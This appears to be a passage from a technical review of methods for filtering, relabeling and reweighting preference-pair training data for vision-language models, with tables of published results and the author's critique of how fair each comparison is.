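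To find out which judge was better, the team had GPT-4o compare images chosen by ImageReward with images chosen by CLIP. ImageReward's choice won 53 times and CLIP's 37 times, with 10 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the result only weakly favors ImageReward. It also depends on how GPT-4o rates images.

### A judge trained for the job

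Ye and colleagues trained a judge specifically to check edits. A large vision-language model had proposed 22.4 million instructions for 5 million images, and image editors turned these into 15.7 million edited images. Checking them all with Qwen2.5-VL-72B would have taken a lot of compute, and that model sometimes described changes that had not happened. The team therefore trained Qwen-Verify, a model a tenth of its size, to detect failed edits and to rewrite the instruction to match what the editor actually did.

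Qwen-Verify was first trained on 200,000 examples that people had screened and corrected, some showing good edits and others showing edits that changed nothing. It was then trained on 20,000 preference pairs, many of which contrasted an accurate description of the edit with one that named the right object but the wrong change. The finished model removed 4.1 million of the edited images, or 26%.

Rewriting the instruction can save pairs that other filters would discard. If the editor draws a plate where the instruction called for a bowl, the photo is still usable as long as the question and answers refer to a plate. This works only if the rewritten instruction describes the photo correctly.

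The team tested the model on 390 edits for which two people had written correct instructions. GPT-4.1 broke each instruction into single changes, such as "cup: replace with bowl". A model gets one point for each real change it names and loses half a point for each change it invents, and the total is divided by the number of real changes. If an editor made two changes and the model named one and invented another, the score would be (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. The published results appear to be multiplied by ten.

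| Group of test edits | Qwen-Verify | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good edits (300) | 6.32 | 5.25 | 4.39 |
| No visible edit (50) | 9.80 | 9.60 | 4.84 |
| Edits prone to misdescription (40) | 6.22 | 6.12 | 3.95 |

Training clearly improved the small model, but its lead over the large one is narrow on two of the three groups. For photos with no visible edit, the lead is one image out of 50. Qwen-Verify is also much better at detecting that nothing changed than at describing a change. The description matters more for preference pairs, because a language model may write the question and both answers from it.

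None of these scores measures how often Qwen-Verify rejects good edits, so the 26% it removed might be almost all failures or might include a million usable images. Qwen-Verify also doesn't check for every kind of fault, and separate tools screen for ugly pictures and for people with misshapen limbs.

### The training model's own probabilities

A developer can avoid a separate judge by using probabilities from the model in training. In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B write both answers in each pair. In some pairs, the chosen answer came from a photo with an enlarged view of the relevant area, and the rejected one came from a copy with that area partly erased. In others, the model saw a clean photo for one answer and a noisy copy for the other. This produced 5,733 pairs, with no guarantee that the better view had led to the better answer.

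Their filter applies two tests, both based on the probabilities the reference model assigns to the answers. The first removes answers with high perplexity, which means the model assigns their tokens low probabilities on average. The second takes the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' average log probabilities per token and keeps the pair if it lies between −0.174 and 0.208, on the assumption that pairs outside this range are too easy, too hard or mislabeled.

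The filter removed 287 pairs. To check the filter, Zhang and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-Max each question with a good and a bad answer written by people, followed by the two generated answers in random order. Qwen3-Max rated the generated answers from 1 to 3 on how close they were to the good human answer. A pair counted as invalid if the chosen answer got the lowest rating or a lower rating than the rejected one.

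| | Invalid, by Qwen3-Max | Valid, by Qwen3-Max | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the filter | 236 | 51 | 287 |
| Kept by the filter | 274 | 5,172 | 5,446 |
| Total | 510 | 5,223 | 5,733 |

The filter removed 287 pairs, of which 236 were invalid, for a precision of 82%. It caught 236 of the 510 invalid pairs in the data, for a recall of 46%. Removing 287 pairs at random would have caught only about 26 invalid ones, so the probabilities carry information about quality. Filtering reduced the share of invalid pairs from 8.9% to 5.0% and removed only 1% of the valid pairs.

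The recall is low partly because of the filter's design. Zhang and colleagues set the range to contain the middle 95% of the pairs, so the filter would have removed about 287 pairs no matter how many were bad. Even if all of those had been bad, recall would have been at most 56%. They say they chose a cautious range to remove only the worst examples and preserve variety.

The range cuts off about 143 pairs at each end. Even if Qwen3-Max labeled every pair at the low end invalid, it must also have labeled at least 93 at the high end invalid. At the high end, the reference model already gave the chosen answer a much higher probability than the rejected one, so the probability gap in favor of the intended label was often largest in pairs that Qwen3-Max labeled invalid. This is hard to explain, and the paper offers no reason for it.

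Qwen3-Max can make mistakes too, and it worked from the text alone, so it could not confirm a generated answer that correctly mentioned a dog neither person had written about. If it wrongly flagged just 3% of the valid pairs, about 160 of the 510 pairs it marked invalid would be mistakes. It could also wrongly accept pairs, because a pair whose two answers both got a 2 counts as valid, although there may be no reason to prefer either.

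### Scoring answers with and without the image

A probability can be high because the photo supports an answer or because the wording is plausible. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, try to separate the two. They first fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 on about 5,700 answers from RLHF-V, the collection with human corrections. The model then writes five answers to each question, and they measure how much more likely fine-tuning has made each one. They do this once with the image, which gives $r_{\text{image}}$, and once without it, which gives $r_{\text{text}}$. Both are changes in the average log probability per token. The score is

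$$S = r_{\text{image}} - 0.7\,\max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}})$$

The second term penalizes answers that gained more without the image than with it. Suppose "a red cup" has an $r_{\text{image}}$ of 0.30 and an $r_{\text{text}}$ of 0.10, while "a coffee mug" has 0.35 and 0.60. The cup incurs no penalty and scores 0.30. The mug loses 0.7 × 0.25 and scores 0.175, so the cup ranks higher even though the mug gained more with the image. The highest-scoring of the five answers becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. After training on these pairs, the procedure runs again, this time comparing the newly trained model with the fine-tuned one.

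Li and colleagues report no direct check of how often the chosen answer is better, but their comparisons of trained models give indirect evidence. The table shows the share of descriptions on Object HalBench that contained an invented object.

| Score used to select pairs | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{text}}$ only | 17.9% | 15.2% |
| $r_{\text{image}}$ only | 18.3% | 14.1% |
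| Full score | 17.3% | 8.7% |

In the first round, a score computed without the image worked about as well as the others. It may have favored answers written like the human corrections, which tend to be more careful. The full score had a large advantage only in the second round.

The size of that advantage is uncertain because the paper reports two different results for the score without the penalty, which is the same as $r_{\text{image}}$. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with invented content after the second round is 14.5% in one result and 12.8% in the other, compared with 11.3% for the full score. The penalty therefore lowers the share by either 3.2 or 1.5 percentage points, and the 1.7-point difference between the two results is larger than the smaller estimate.

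IRIS divides each answer's score by its number of tokens so that long answers don't score low just because of their length, but the best answer can still be much longer or shorter than the worst. For questions that ask for a description, IRIS flags pairs with such a length gap and replaces the chosen answer with the human-corrected one from the fine-tuning data. It does the same when the selected pair clearly contradicts the human-corrected answer, and drops a pair only if its answers are identical or unusable.

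Repairing a pair preserves the question, which matters in a set of only 5,700. But some chosen answers are then human corrections while the rejected ones come from the model, so the repair could replace a length cue with a style cue. Li and colleagues don't define the length test in the published procedure or say how many pairs it changed.

The strongest argument for such scores is speed. Writing and scoring the answers took 1.5 hours on eight GPUs, or about 16 minutes per 1,000 questions. Li and colleagues cite a figure of three hours per 1,000 for RLAIF-V, in which a larger model checks the claims in each answer one by one. That is about 11 times as long, but the hardware differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

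### Human review

Human judgment is the usual standard for testing the other filters, but few projects can afford to have people check every pair. In SafetyPairs, people checked the candidates that remained after the automatic check had removed most of them. In VaPR, annotators examined 500 of the 30,000 pairs to estimate the error rate, but did not clean the rest.

A moderate-sized sample is enough for such an estimate. In the example at the start of this section, 8.1% of the 7,400 remaining pairs are bad. Reviewers would need to check about 700 pairs to measure that share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

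That sample would include none of the 1,200 good pairs that the filter dropped, so reviewers have to check the discards as well. In a random sample of 200 from the 2,600 discarded pairs, they would find about 92 good ones, which implies a total of 1,200, give or take 180. A developer who learned this could loosen the cutoff or send borderline pairs to a second judge. Neither *SafetyPairs* nor *UnicEdit-10M* reports such a check, although their filters rejected 72% and 26% of the edits, respectively.

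## Does filtering improve the trained model?

Filtering can raise the share of good pairs without improving the trained model, because it also reduces the amount of data. Only a training experiment can show which effect is larger, and the result depends on what the filtered data is compared with.

### What a fair test needs

The example filter in the previous section keeps 7,400 of 10,000 pairs when 20% are bad. A developer could train one model on those 7,400 pairs and another on all 10,000. Comparing the models would show whether to use the filter on this data, but the two training sets differ in size as well as quality. A model trained on 7,400 pairs drawn at random from the 10,000 is a better control for testing whether the filter picks good pairs.

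The two comparisons can give opposite results. The table adds a random subset of the same size to the earlier count of correct pairs minus reversed pairs.

| Bad pairs at the start | Surplus in all 10,000 pairs | Surplus after filtering | Surplus in a random subset of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 7,925 | 7,403 |
| 20% | 6,000 | 6,200 | 4,440 |
| 50% | 0 | 2,750 | 0 |

When 5% of the pairs are bad, training on the filtered data works better than training on the random subset but worse than training on the full data. When 20% are bad, it works better than both, by 40% over the random subset but only 3% over the full data.

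A fair test also keeps the training the same, including the number of steps. One pass through 7,400 pairs has 26% fewer steps than one pass through 10,000. Only one thing should change at a time, because an experiment that both filters the images and rewrites the answers can't show which change helped. Each version also needs several runs, because two runs on the same data can end with different scores. On a test with 300 questions, a difference of one percentage point is only three answers.

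None of the vision-language experiments below meets all four conditions.

### Equal numbers of processed and raw pairs

For edited images, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, came closest. Their method, S-VCO, is the one mentioned earlier that trains in both directions. For the answer $y_w$, which fits the photo $m_w$ and contradicts $m_l$, it adds two losses:

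$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q)}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, q)}\right)$$

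The first loss falls as the matching photo makes the answer more likely than it is with no photo, and the second falls as the contradicting photo makes it less likely. Both losses measure the change from the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives "a red cup" a probability of 0.2 with the cup photo, with the bowl photo and with no photo. After training, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two margins are 0.041 and 0.069. They add up to 0.110, the margin of the ordinary image-side loss in the same example. Unlike the ordinary loss, the first S-VCO loss would stay at 0.693 if the model only learned to give "a red cup" a lower probability with the bowl photo.

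S-VCO then adds the same two losses for "a bowl", with the photos' roles swapped. If an edit fails and both photos show the cup, the model wrongly learns to reject "a red cup" for one of them and to answer "a bowl" instead.

Wu and colleagues built their data set, MVC, from two public collections of paired images, most of them made by inpainting or editing. Their filter keeps a pair only if the similarity between its images is below 0.5 according to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and above 0.7 according to SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. The first threshold removes pairs that hardly differ, and the second removes pairs that differ too much. The finished set contains 7,189 (12%) of the 60,143 source pairs with a changed object or attribute. They did not filter pairs that only swap left and right.

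An edit that left the cup unchanged would probably fail the DINOv2 test. But neither encoder takes the question or the answers as input, so an edit that replaced the laptop instead of the cup could pass. A correct edit to a small cup could also fail, because most of the photo stays the same.

After filtering, GPT-4o wrote a question for each pair and reworded the original captions as answers. The team trained LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B on the resulting 11,149 pairs. As a control, they trained the same model with the same loss and settings on 11,149 random pairs from the unprocessed collections. They also trained a version on the processed pairs without the second direction of the loss.

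| Test | Before training | Processed pairs | Raw pairs | Processed pairs, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench, score | 2.74 | 3.28 | 3.10 | 3.16 |
| MMHalBench, answers with invented content | 46% | 35% | 35% | 39% |
| CV-Bench | 67.6 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 70.1 |
| MMVP | 69.0 | 73.0 | 71.3 | 71.7 |
| RealworldQA | 57.5 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 56.2 |
| MM-Vet | 41.0 | 44.0 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 74.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 84.8 |
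| TextVQA | 58.6 | 60.3 | 59.2 | 59.9 |
| ScienceQA | 74.8 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 |
| Average relative gain | | 8.59% | 6.83% | 5.98% |

Processing raised the average gain by 1.76 percentage points. The processed pairs gave better results on four measures, the raw pairs on three, and two were tied. Almost all of the difference in the average comes from MM-Vet and the MMHalBench score, both of which use GPT-4 models as graders.

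The filter may not have caused that difference, because the raw pairs also lacked GPT-4o's questions and rewording. The raw pairs may also have contained a different mix of changes from MVC. Changes of position make up 27% of MVC but 45% of the source collections, and the paper doesn't give their share in the raw sample. Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs. They saved a checkpoint every 31 steps, or about 22 per run, and reported the one with the best average on these same tests. This probably inflates all the gains and makes small differences between them less reliable.

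Removing the second direction of the loss had a more consistent effect, and the model did worse on every measure except ScienceQA. Removing it also halved the number of loss terms from each pair, so the drop may partly reflect less training. Still, the choice of loss seems to have mattered more than the processing. S-VCO gained 6.83% with raw pairs, while DPO gained 4.70% and mDPO 4.67% with processed ones.

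### Correcting labels instead of dropping pairs

Cleaning helps most clearly when the data is used to train a reward model. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often its reward model ranked answers correctly on three benchmarks totaling 6,128 pairs.

They first built 337,000 pairs about single images. For each question, one randomly chosen model usually wrote all the candidate answers, so that style would not reveal which answer was better. GPT-5.2 then scored the answers twice, once side by side and once individually, with a reference answer. They kept a pair only if both rounds of scoring ranked its answers in the same order.

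This agreement filter cut the set from 405,000 pairs to 337,000 and raised accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%, with gains on all three benchmarks. In a separate run, a random sample of 50,000 filtered pairs gave 77.5%, which is also higher than the result from all 405,000 unfiltered pairs. The filter may have helped partly by removing close calls, since those pairs are the most likely to change order between two scorings.

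Zhang and colleagues then added 133,000 pairs about multiple images, for a total of 470,000, and tested the effect of mixing in five public collections.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| With five uncurated collections | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 75.5% |
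| With three curated collections | 869,000 | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| With five curated collections | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

Doubling the data without cleaning it cost 3.9 percentage points. With cleaning, the same collections added 1.1 points, so curation mostly prevented harm.

The curation has three steps:

1. Several reward models score each pair. If on balance they favor the rejected answer, the pair becomes a candidate for reversal, and the team reverses the labels of the half with the strongest disagreement.
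2. The reward model trained so far scores the pairs. Those whose labels it agrees with stay in the set.
3. Several vision-language models judge the remaining pairs, each seeing the two answers in both orders. The majority decides the label, and only ties leave the set.

The team trained a new reward model on the result, repeated the second and third steps on all the data, and trained once more. They did this first with three collections and then with the other two.

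Curation removed 13,000 of 942,000 pairs, or 1.4%, so relabeling probably contributed more to the gain than removal did. The paper doesn't report how many labels changed. The compared datasets are nearly the same size, but the comparison isn't limited to the public collections, because the procedure also rechecked the initial data.

Relabeling can help more than removal because correcting a reversed pair raises the surplus by two, while dropping it raises the surplus by one. But mistakenly reversing a correct pair lowers the surplus by two, while dropping it lowers the surplus by one. If the filter from the start of this section reversed the pairs it flags instead of dropping them, the surplus would rise from 6,000 to 6,400 with 20% bad pairs, compared with 6,200 for dropping them. With 5% bad pairs, it would fall from 9,000 to 6,850, because 80% of the flagged pairs were already correct.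 Relabeling is worthwhile only if more than half of the flagged pairs are wrong, and it can't fix a pair whose image is broken or whose answers are both false.

With the uncurated data, the score on MM-RLHF-RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 92.9%, while scores on the other two benchmarks fell. MM-RLHF-RewardBench comes from the same project as MM-RLHF, one of the five collections. A reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained only on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs scored 94.7% on this benchmark but 51.2%, close to chance, on VL-RewardBench. In MM-RLHF, a fixed set of models wrote the answers, and the chosen ones often came from the stronger models. A reward model could therefore learn to recognize the styles of the models whose answers are usually chosen, which would raise its score on this benchmark.

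The results with curated data fit this explanation. The score rose from 82.4% to 89.4% when MM-RLHF was added to the training data. The benchmark also has only 170 pairs, so the difference between 92.9% and 89.4% is six pairs.

The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. Training on the uncurated data clearly lowered overall accuracy, which counts every pair equally. But it raised the plain average of the three benchmark scores from 81.0% to 81.7%, because that average gives those 170 pairs a third of the weight.

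Zhang and colleagues also used their finished reward model to label data for DPO, and the resulting model did better than models trained on labels from two other reward models. They did not repeat this with the reward model trained on uncurated data, so it is unknown how much the curation itself helps a model that writes answers.

### Removing easy pairs

Some filters look for pairs the model would learn little from, rather than pairs that are wrong. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO overfits to pairs whose answers are easy to tell apart. They estimate how easy each pair is by using CLIP to measure how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one, and LLaVA-1.5-7B to measure how much more probable the chosen answer is.

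The paper that introduces DA-DPO uses a data set of 180,000 pairs, with rejected answers that come from weakened images or inserted errors. It trains LLaVA-1.5-7B on all the pairs, and then again after removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50%. DA-DPO itself keeps every pair but gives the pairs different weights.

| Training | POPE | Object HalBench, descriptions with invented objects | GQA | SEED-Bench |
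|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 84.3 | 43.3% | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| Without the easiest 10% | 84.9 | 39.0% | 53.4 | 50.3 |
| Without the easiest 25% | 84.3 | 38.3% | 53.3 | 51.1 |
| Without the easiest 50% | 85.5 | 42.7% | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| All pairs, reweighted | 85.9 | 37.7% | 59.8 | 64.8 |

Removing easy pairs improved results on GQA, a test of reasoning about photos, and worsened them on SEED-Bench. On Object HalBench it helped at first, but most of the gain was gone at 50% removal. Qiu and colleagues think that removal also discards useful variety. They did not remove equal numbers of pairs at random for comparison, so their experiment can't separate the effect of losing variety from the effect of having less data.

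Reweighting had the best result in every column, though its lead on Object HalBench is doubtful. The paper gives its result on that benchmark as 37.7% in this comparison but 39.7% in three other places, and 39.7% would put it behind two of the filtered versions.

The reweighting multiplies $\beta$ by a number between 1 and 2, with higher values for easier pairs. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off sooner, so easy pairs lose influence on training earlier. At the start of training, though, a pair with a multiplier of 2 has twice the weight in the gradient of a pair with a multiplier of 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, its weight becomes the smaller of the two only after the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown about 82-fold. Long answers can reach that point quickly, while short ones may never reach it.

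Some of DA-DPO's gain over ordinary DPO comes from the choice of $\beta$. Qiu and colleagues used 0.2 for DA-DPO, the best value they found, and 0.1 for DPO, a value from earlier work. On AMBER, 35.7% of descriptions contained invented content with DPO and 28.0% with DA-DPO, but raising $\beta$ to 0.2 brought DPO down to 30.0%. The advantage on SEED-Bench is more robust. Over four values of $\beta$, DA-DPO scored between 58.4 and 64.8, and DPO between 47.9 and 57.7.

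Filtering out easy pairs can raise the share of mislabeled ones. An easy pair may be correctly labeled, and a pair may look hard because its label is wrong, since both CLIP and LLaVA would then tend to prefer the answer labeled as rejected. If 5% of the pairs are mislabeled and none of these are among the easiest half, removing that half raises the share to 10%.

A second experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that this happens. They split the data into four equal parts by difficulty and trained a model on each, so each model had the same number of training pairs.

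| Part of the data | Invented objects, difficulty by CLIP | Invented objects, difficulty by LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter | 41.3% | 46.7% |
| Second quarter | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Third quarter | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Easiest quarter | 52.7% | 46.3% |

These numbers are again shares of descriptions on Object HalBench. When difficulty was estimated with CLIP, training on harder pairs gave better results. When it was estimated with LLaVA, the hardest quarter gave slightly worse results than the easiest. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this hardest quarter contains pairs whose rejected answer is correct. LLaVA gives the rejected answer the higher probability in about 36% of all pairs, and every pair in the hardest quarter by its estimate is one of these.

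By either estimate, training on the second quarter alone worked about as well on this test as training on all 180,000 pairs, which gave 43.3%. Much of the data was evidently redundant for this test, although no single difficulty cutoff would reliably select the useful part.

### Dropping pairs without a clear winner

In other data sets, many pairs have no better answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) describes CHAIR-DPO, one of the methods whose trained models named fewer objects in Lee's test. The model writes two answers, and an object detector determines which one has the smaller share of invented objects. In nearly 90% of pairs the shares are equal, so their labels are arbitrary.

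The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without these ties. The table shows results on AMBER, where the original model invented content in 35.0% of descriptions and named 51.7% of the objects.

| $\beta$ | Invented content, with ties | Invented content, without ties | Objects named, with ties | Objects named, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 18.4% | 50.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.3 | 20.2% | 16.2% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
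| 0.2 | 17.2% | 14.7% | 48.4% | 46.6% |

Training worked fairly well even when most of the labels were arbitrary, as the derivation for reversed labels predicts.

Dropping the ties reduced invented content at every setting, but the model also named fewer real objects. Lowering $\beta$ had the same two effects. With ties and a $\beta$ of 0.2, the rates for invented content and real objects were 17.2% and 48.4%, close to the 18.4% and 48.7% without ties at a $\beta$ of 0.5. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the filter therefore seems to have acted much like stronger training. Its clearest advantage is saving most of the computation.

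*VisualDeltas* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used known answers as the filter. Qwen2.5-VL answers each question once from the original image and once from a copy shrunk to a tenth of its width and height. The answer from the original image becomes the chosen one. On HiTab, a set of questions about tables, only the chosen answer was right in 38.3% of cases, and only the other answer was right in 4.6%. The label was therefore reversed in about 11% of the pairs with exactly one right answer.

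Because so few pairs are reversed, a filter has little to fix. Keeping only pairs in which a right answer was chosen over a wrong one raised the 7B model's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions, a different set of table questions, by 1.4 to 2.8 points, depending on the training data. For the 3B model, the same filter lowered accuracy in two of three cases. Huang and colleagues report that most of the differences were between 0.3 and 1.5 points, in either direction. The filtered sets were smaller, so roughly equal results also mean the discarded pairs contributed little.

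### Evidence from text and from other image data

Experiments on text more often use a random subset of the same size as a control. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) trained LLaMA-3-8B on either the half of one group of preference pairs with the highest quality scores or a random half of that group. Training on the high-scoring half gave consistently better results with both DPO and SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model.

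A filtered subset can beat a random sample without beating the full dataset. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) used ordinary fine-tuning and found that a model trained on 4,000 examples picked by a judge scored 42.64%, higher than one trained on a random sample. Training on the full set, which was more than twice as large, gave about the same score, and no filtered set beat it. The 5% row of this section's first table shows the same pattern, which suggests that most of the rejected examples were usable.

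The benefit of filtering also varies by data set. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a text-only judge, compared examples chosen by a reward model with an equal number chosen at random. The reward model's selection helped greatly on some data sets and less on others, and the developers used these results to decide which data sets to filter.

A filter can also fail because it can't identify the bad pairs, even when removing them would help. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates which users chose carefully between two answers and drops the other users' labels. When one answer came from a strong model and the other from a weak one, filtering raised the trained model's win rate from 58% to 64%. When both came from the same model, careless users were hard to identify, and the win rate stayed at 59%. With an ideal filter, given the identities of the careless users, the win rate reached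 67% in both cases.

Filtering by strict agreement between judges has had mixed results. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) kept only 1,871 of 54,236 text pairs. These covered 184 of 200 topic clusters, compared with 187 for a random set of the same size. But after training on the filtered data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the MT-Bench conversation test fell from 7.85 to 7.80, a smaller drop than with the other preference methods.

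*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) tested the steps of a filtering recipe for text pairs separately. The trained model did worse than one trained on TuluDPO, an existing data mixture, when the recipe left out the step that removes pairs whose chosen answer has a lower reward score than the rejected one. Using only that step usually gave worse results than using only quality filtering, so the benefit came from combining them.

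Two experiments with vision-language models used instruction data, which has one answer per question and no preference labels. *FineVision* (2025) scored examples on four kinds of quality and removed those below various cutoffs. The resulting models generally did no better than one trained on all the data. *Data-DPO* (2026) compared several ways of selecting 10% of a data set to train LLaVA-1.5-7B. In this small subset, avoiding repetition mattered far more than picking the examples with the highest scores. Selecting by the model's own preferences gave 92.3% of the performance of the full data. Adding a quality score raised this to 93.3%, while adding a measure of diversity raised it to 99.3%.

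The table lists all of these comparisons. "Training" means the model and method.

| Work | What the filter targeted | Held fixed | Also changed | Result of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Image pairs that differ too little or too much | Number of pairs, training | Wording of questions and answers | Average gain of 8.59% instead of 6.83%, worse on three of nine measures |
| Zhang and colleagues, agreement | Answers with inconsistent scores | Training | 17% fewer pairs | Reward-model accuracy up from 76.9% to 78.7% |
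| Zhang and colleagues, curation | Doubtful labels, mostly corrected | Training, nearly the number of pairs | Initial data also rechecked | Reward-model accuracy up from 75.5% to 80.5% |
| Qiu and colleagues, removal | Easy pairs | Training | 10–50% fewer pairs | Better on GQA, worse on SEED-Bench |
| Qiu and colleagues, quarters | One level of difficulty | Number of pairs, training | | Best level depends on the estimate |
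| Compagnoni and colleagues | Ties | Training, $\beta$ | Nearly 90% fewer pairs | Less invented content, fewer real objects named |
| Huang and colleagues | Pairs other than right over wrong | Training | Fewer pairs | Mostly small differences, in both directions |
| *Data-DPO* | Low-quality instructions | Number of examples, training | | 93.3% of full performance instead of 92.3% |
| *FineVision* | Low-quality instructions | Training | Fewer examples | Generally no gain |
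| *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* | Low-quality text pairs | Number of pairs, training | | Consistent gain |
| *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* | Low-quality text examples | Number of examples, training | | Better than random, not better than the full set |
| *Atla Selene Mini* | Low-reward text examples | Number of examples | | Large gain on some data sets, smaller on others |
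| *Users as Annotators* | Careless users' labels | Training | Fewer pairs | Gain of 0 to 6 points in win rate |
| *Less Data, Better Alignment* | Text pairs on which judges disagree | Original model as the baseline | | Llama slightly below its original score |
| *When Data is the Algorithm* | Text pairs with inconsistent rewards | Other filtering steps | Mix of data | Worse without this step |

Filtering improved the trained model most when the data contained many wrong labels and the filter used good evidence to identify them, such as a reference answer or the judgments of several independent judges. Filters that relied on a general quality score helped less, and sometimes not at all.

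A stricter test for vision-language models would compare training on the full data, a filtered set and a random subset of the same size as the filtered set, with three runs each. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 180,000 pairs took Qiu and colleagues about seven hours. At that speed, the nine runs would take at most 63 hours.

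## What can filtering not remove, and what bias can it add?

A filter changes a data set only by deciding which examples stay. If examples of kind $k$ make up a share $s_k$ of the data and the filter accepts a fraction $a_k$ of them, their share afterward is

$$s_k' = \frac{s_k a_k}{\sum_j s_j a_j}$$

The denominator is the fraction of all pairs that the filter keeps. A kind of example makes up a larger share of the data after filtering if its acceptance rate is above this fraction, and a smaller share if it is below.

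Filtering cannot change a share that starts at 0% or 100%. If the language model never proposed a plate, no filter can produce pairs about plates. Similarly, if "a bowl" is the chosen answer in every pair, it is still the chosen answer in every pair that survives, however strict the filter.

Filtering can weaken such a pattern only if the data contains exceptions, and it may have to remove much of the data to do so. To get equal numbers from 9,000 bowl pairs and 1,000 others, a developer has to throw away 8,000 correct pairs.

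### An error the filter never catches

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs. Most are good, 1,500 have errors that the judge usually detects, and 500 have errors that it never detects.

| Kind of pair | Before | Acceptance rate | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8,000 | 85% | 6,800 | 80% | 91.3% |
| Visible error | 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 15% | 2.0% |
| Hidden error | 500 | 100% | 500 | 5% | 6.7% |
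| All | 10,000 | 74.5% | 7,450 | | |

Filtering lowers the total error rate from 20% to 8.7%, but hidden errors rise from 5% to 6.7% of the pairs. A developer who checks the result with the same judge will miss the hidden errors and conclude that at most 2% of the pairs are bad.

The share of these pairs would rise even if the judge accepted them as often as good ones. At an acceptance rate of 85%, 425 of them would remain among 7,375 pairs, or 5.8%.

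A stricter cutoff can raise the share of bad pairs that remain. If the judge accepted only 60% of the good pairs and 2% of the visible errors, 5,330 pairs would remain, and 9.9% of them would be bad. The developer would discard 2,000 more good pairs to remove 120 more bad ones.

Errors that a judge always misses probably have something in common, such as a type of object the judge misreads, so they tend to act as bias rather than noise.

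### Judges that share the generator's weaknesses

Hidden errors are most likely when the judge and the model that made the pair have the same weakness. For vision-language models, most of the evidence is indirect. In the Princeton experiment, for example, Qwen3-VL 32B misread rare layouts far more often than common ones. If it filtered a correctly labeled set with equal numbers of both and kept only the images it read correctly, the share of rare layouts would fall from 50% to 33%. Most of the discarded images would be the unusual examples that developers edit images to create.

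In *VISA*, Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a generator from the same family as the model they train. Qwen3.5-27B writes instructions and answers about images, and they train the smaller Qwen3.5-4B on about 15,000 of the results. Code checks requirements such as word count, and language-model judges check requirements about meaning or the image.

The team then reuses the same checks as the reward in reinforcement learning. The reward is the share of an instruction's requirements that the answer meets, so an answer that meets three of four should get 0.75. If a judge wrongly passes the fourth, the answer gets 1. The judge's blind spots have more influence here than in a filter, because reinforcement learning encourages the model to make more of the errors that the judge misses, instead of only letting through those the generator happened to make.

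Fine-tuning on the checked data raised Qwen3.5-4B's score for meeting output requirements from 62.7 to 67.2, but its score on questions that depend more on perceiving the image went from 55.0 to 54.0. That drop is one answer out of 100, so it is only weak evidence that the checks work better on wording than on pictures. Reinforcement learning then raised the perception score to 59.0, so this test shows no sign that the reward misled the model. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often their judges miss errors by Qwen models.

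An experiment without images shows how poorly a model can judge its own answers. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, a task with known answers. For 60.4% of matrices, at least one of the model's 50 candidate answers was within 1% of the truth. The candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2% of matrices, slightly less often than when the model produced a single answer.

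A stronger judge from another model generation does not always select better training data, though. Feng and colleagues also had Llama-2-7B summarize news articles and trained a new copy on selected summaries. When Llama-2 selected the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability, the new copy did better than the original. When a fine-tuned Llama-3 selected them, the new copy did about as well as with random selection, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself.

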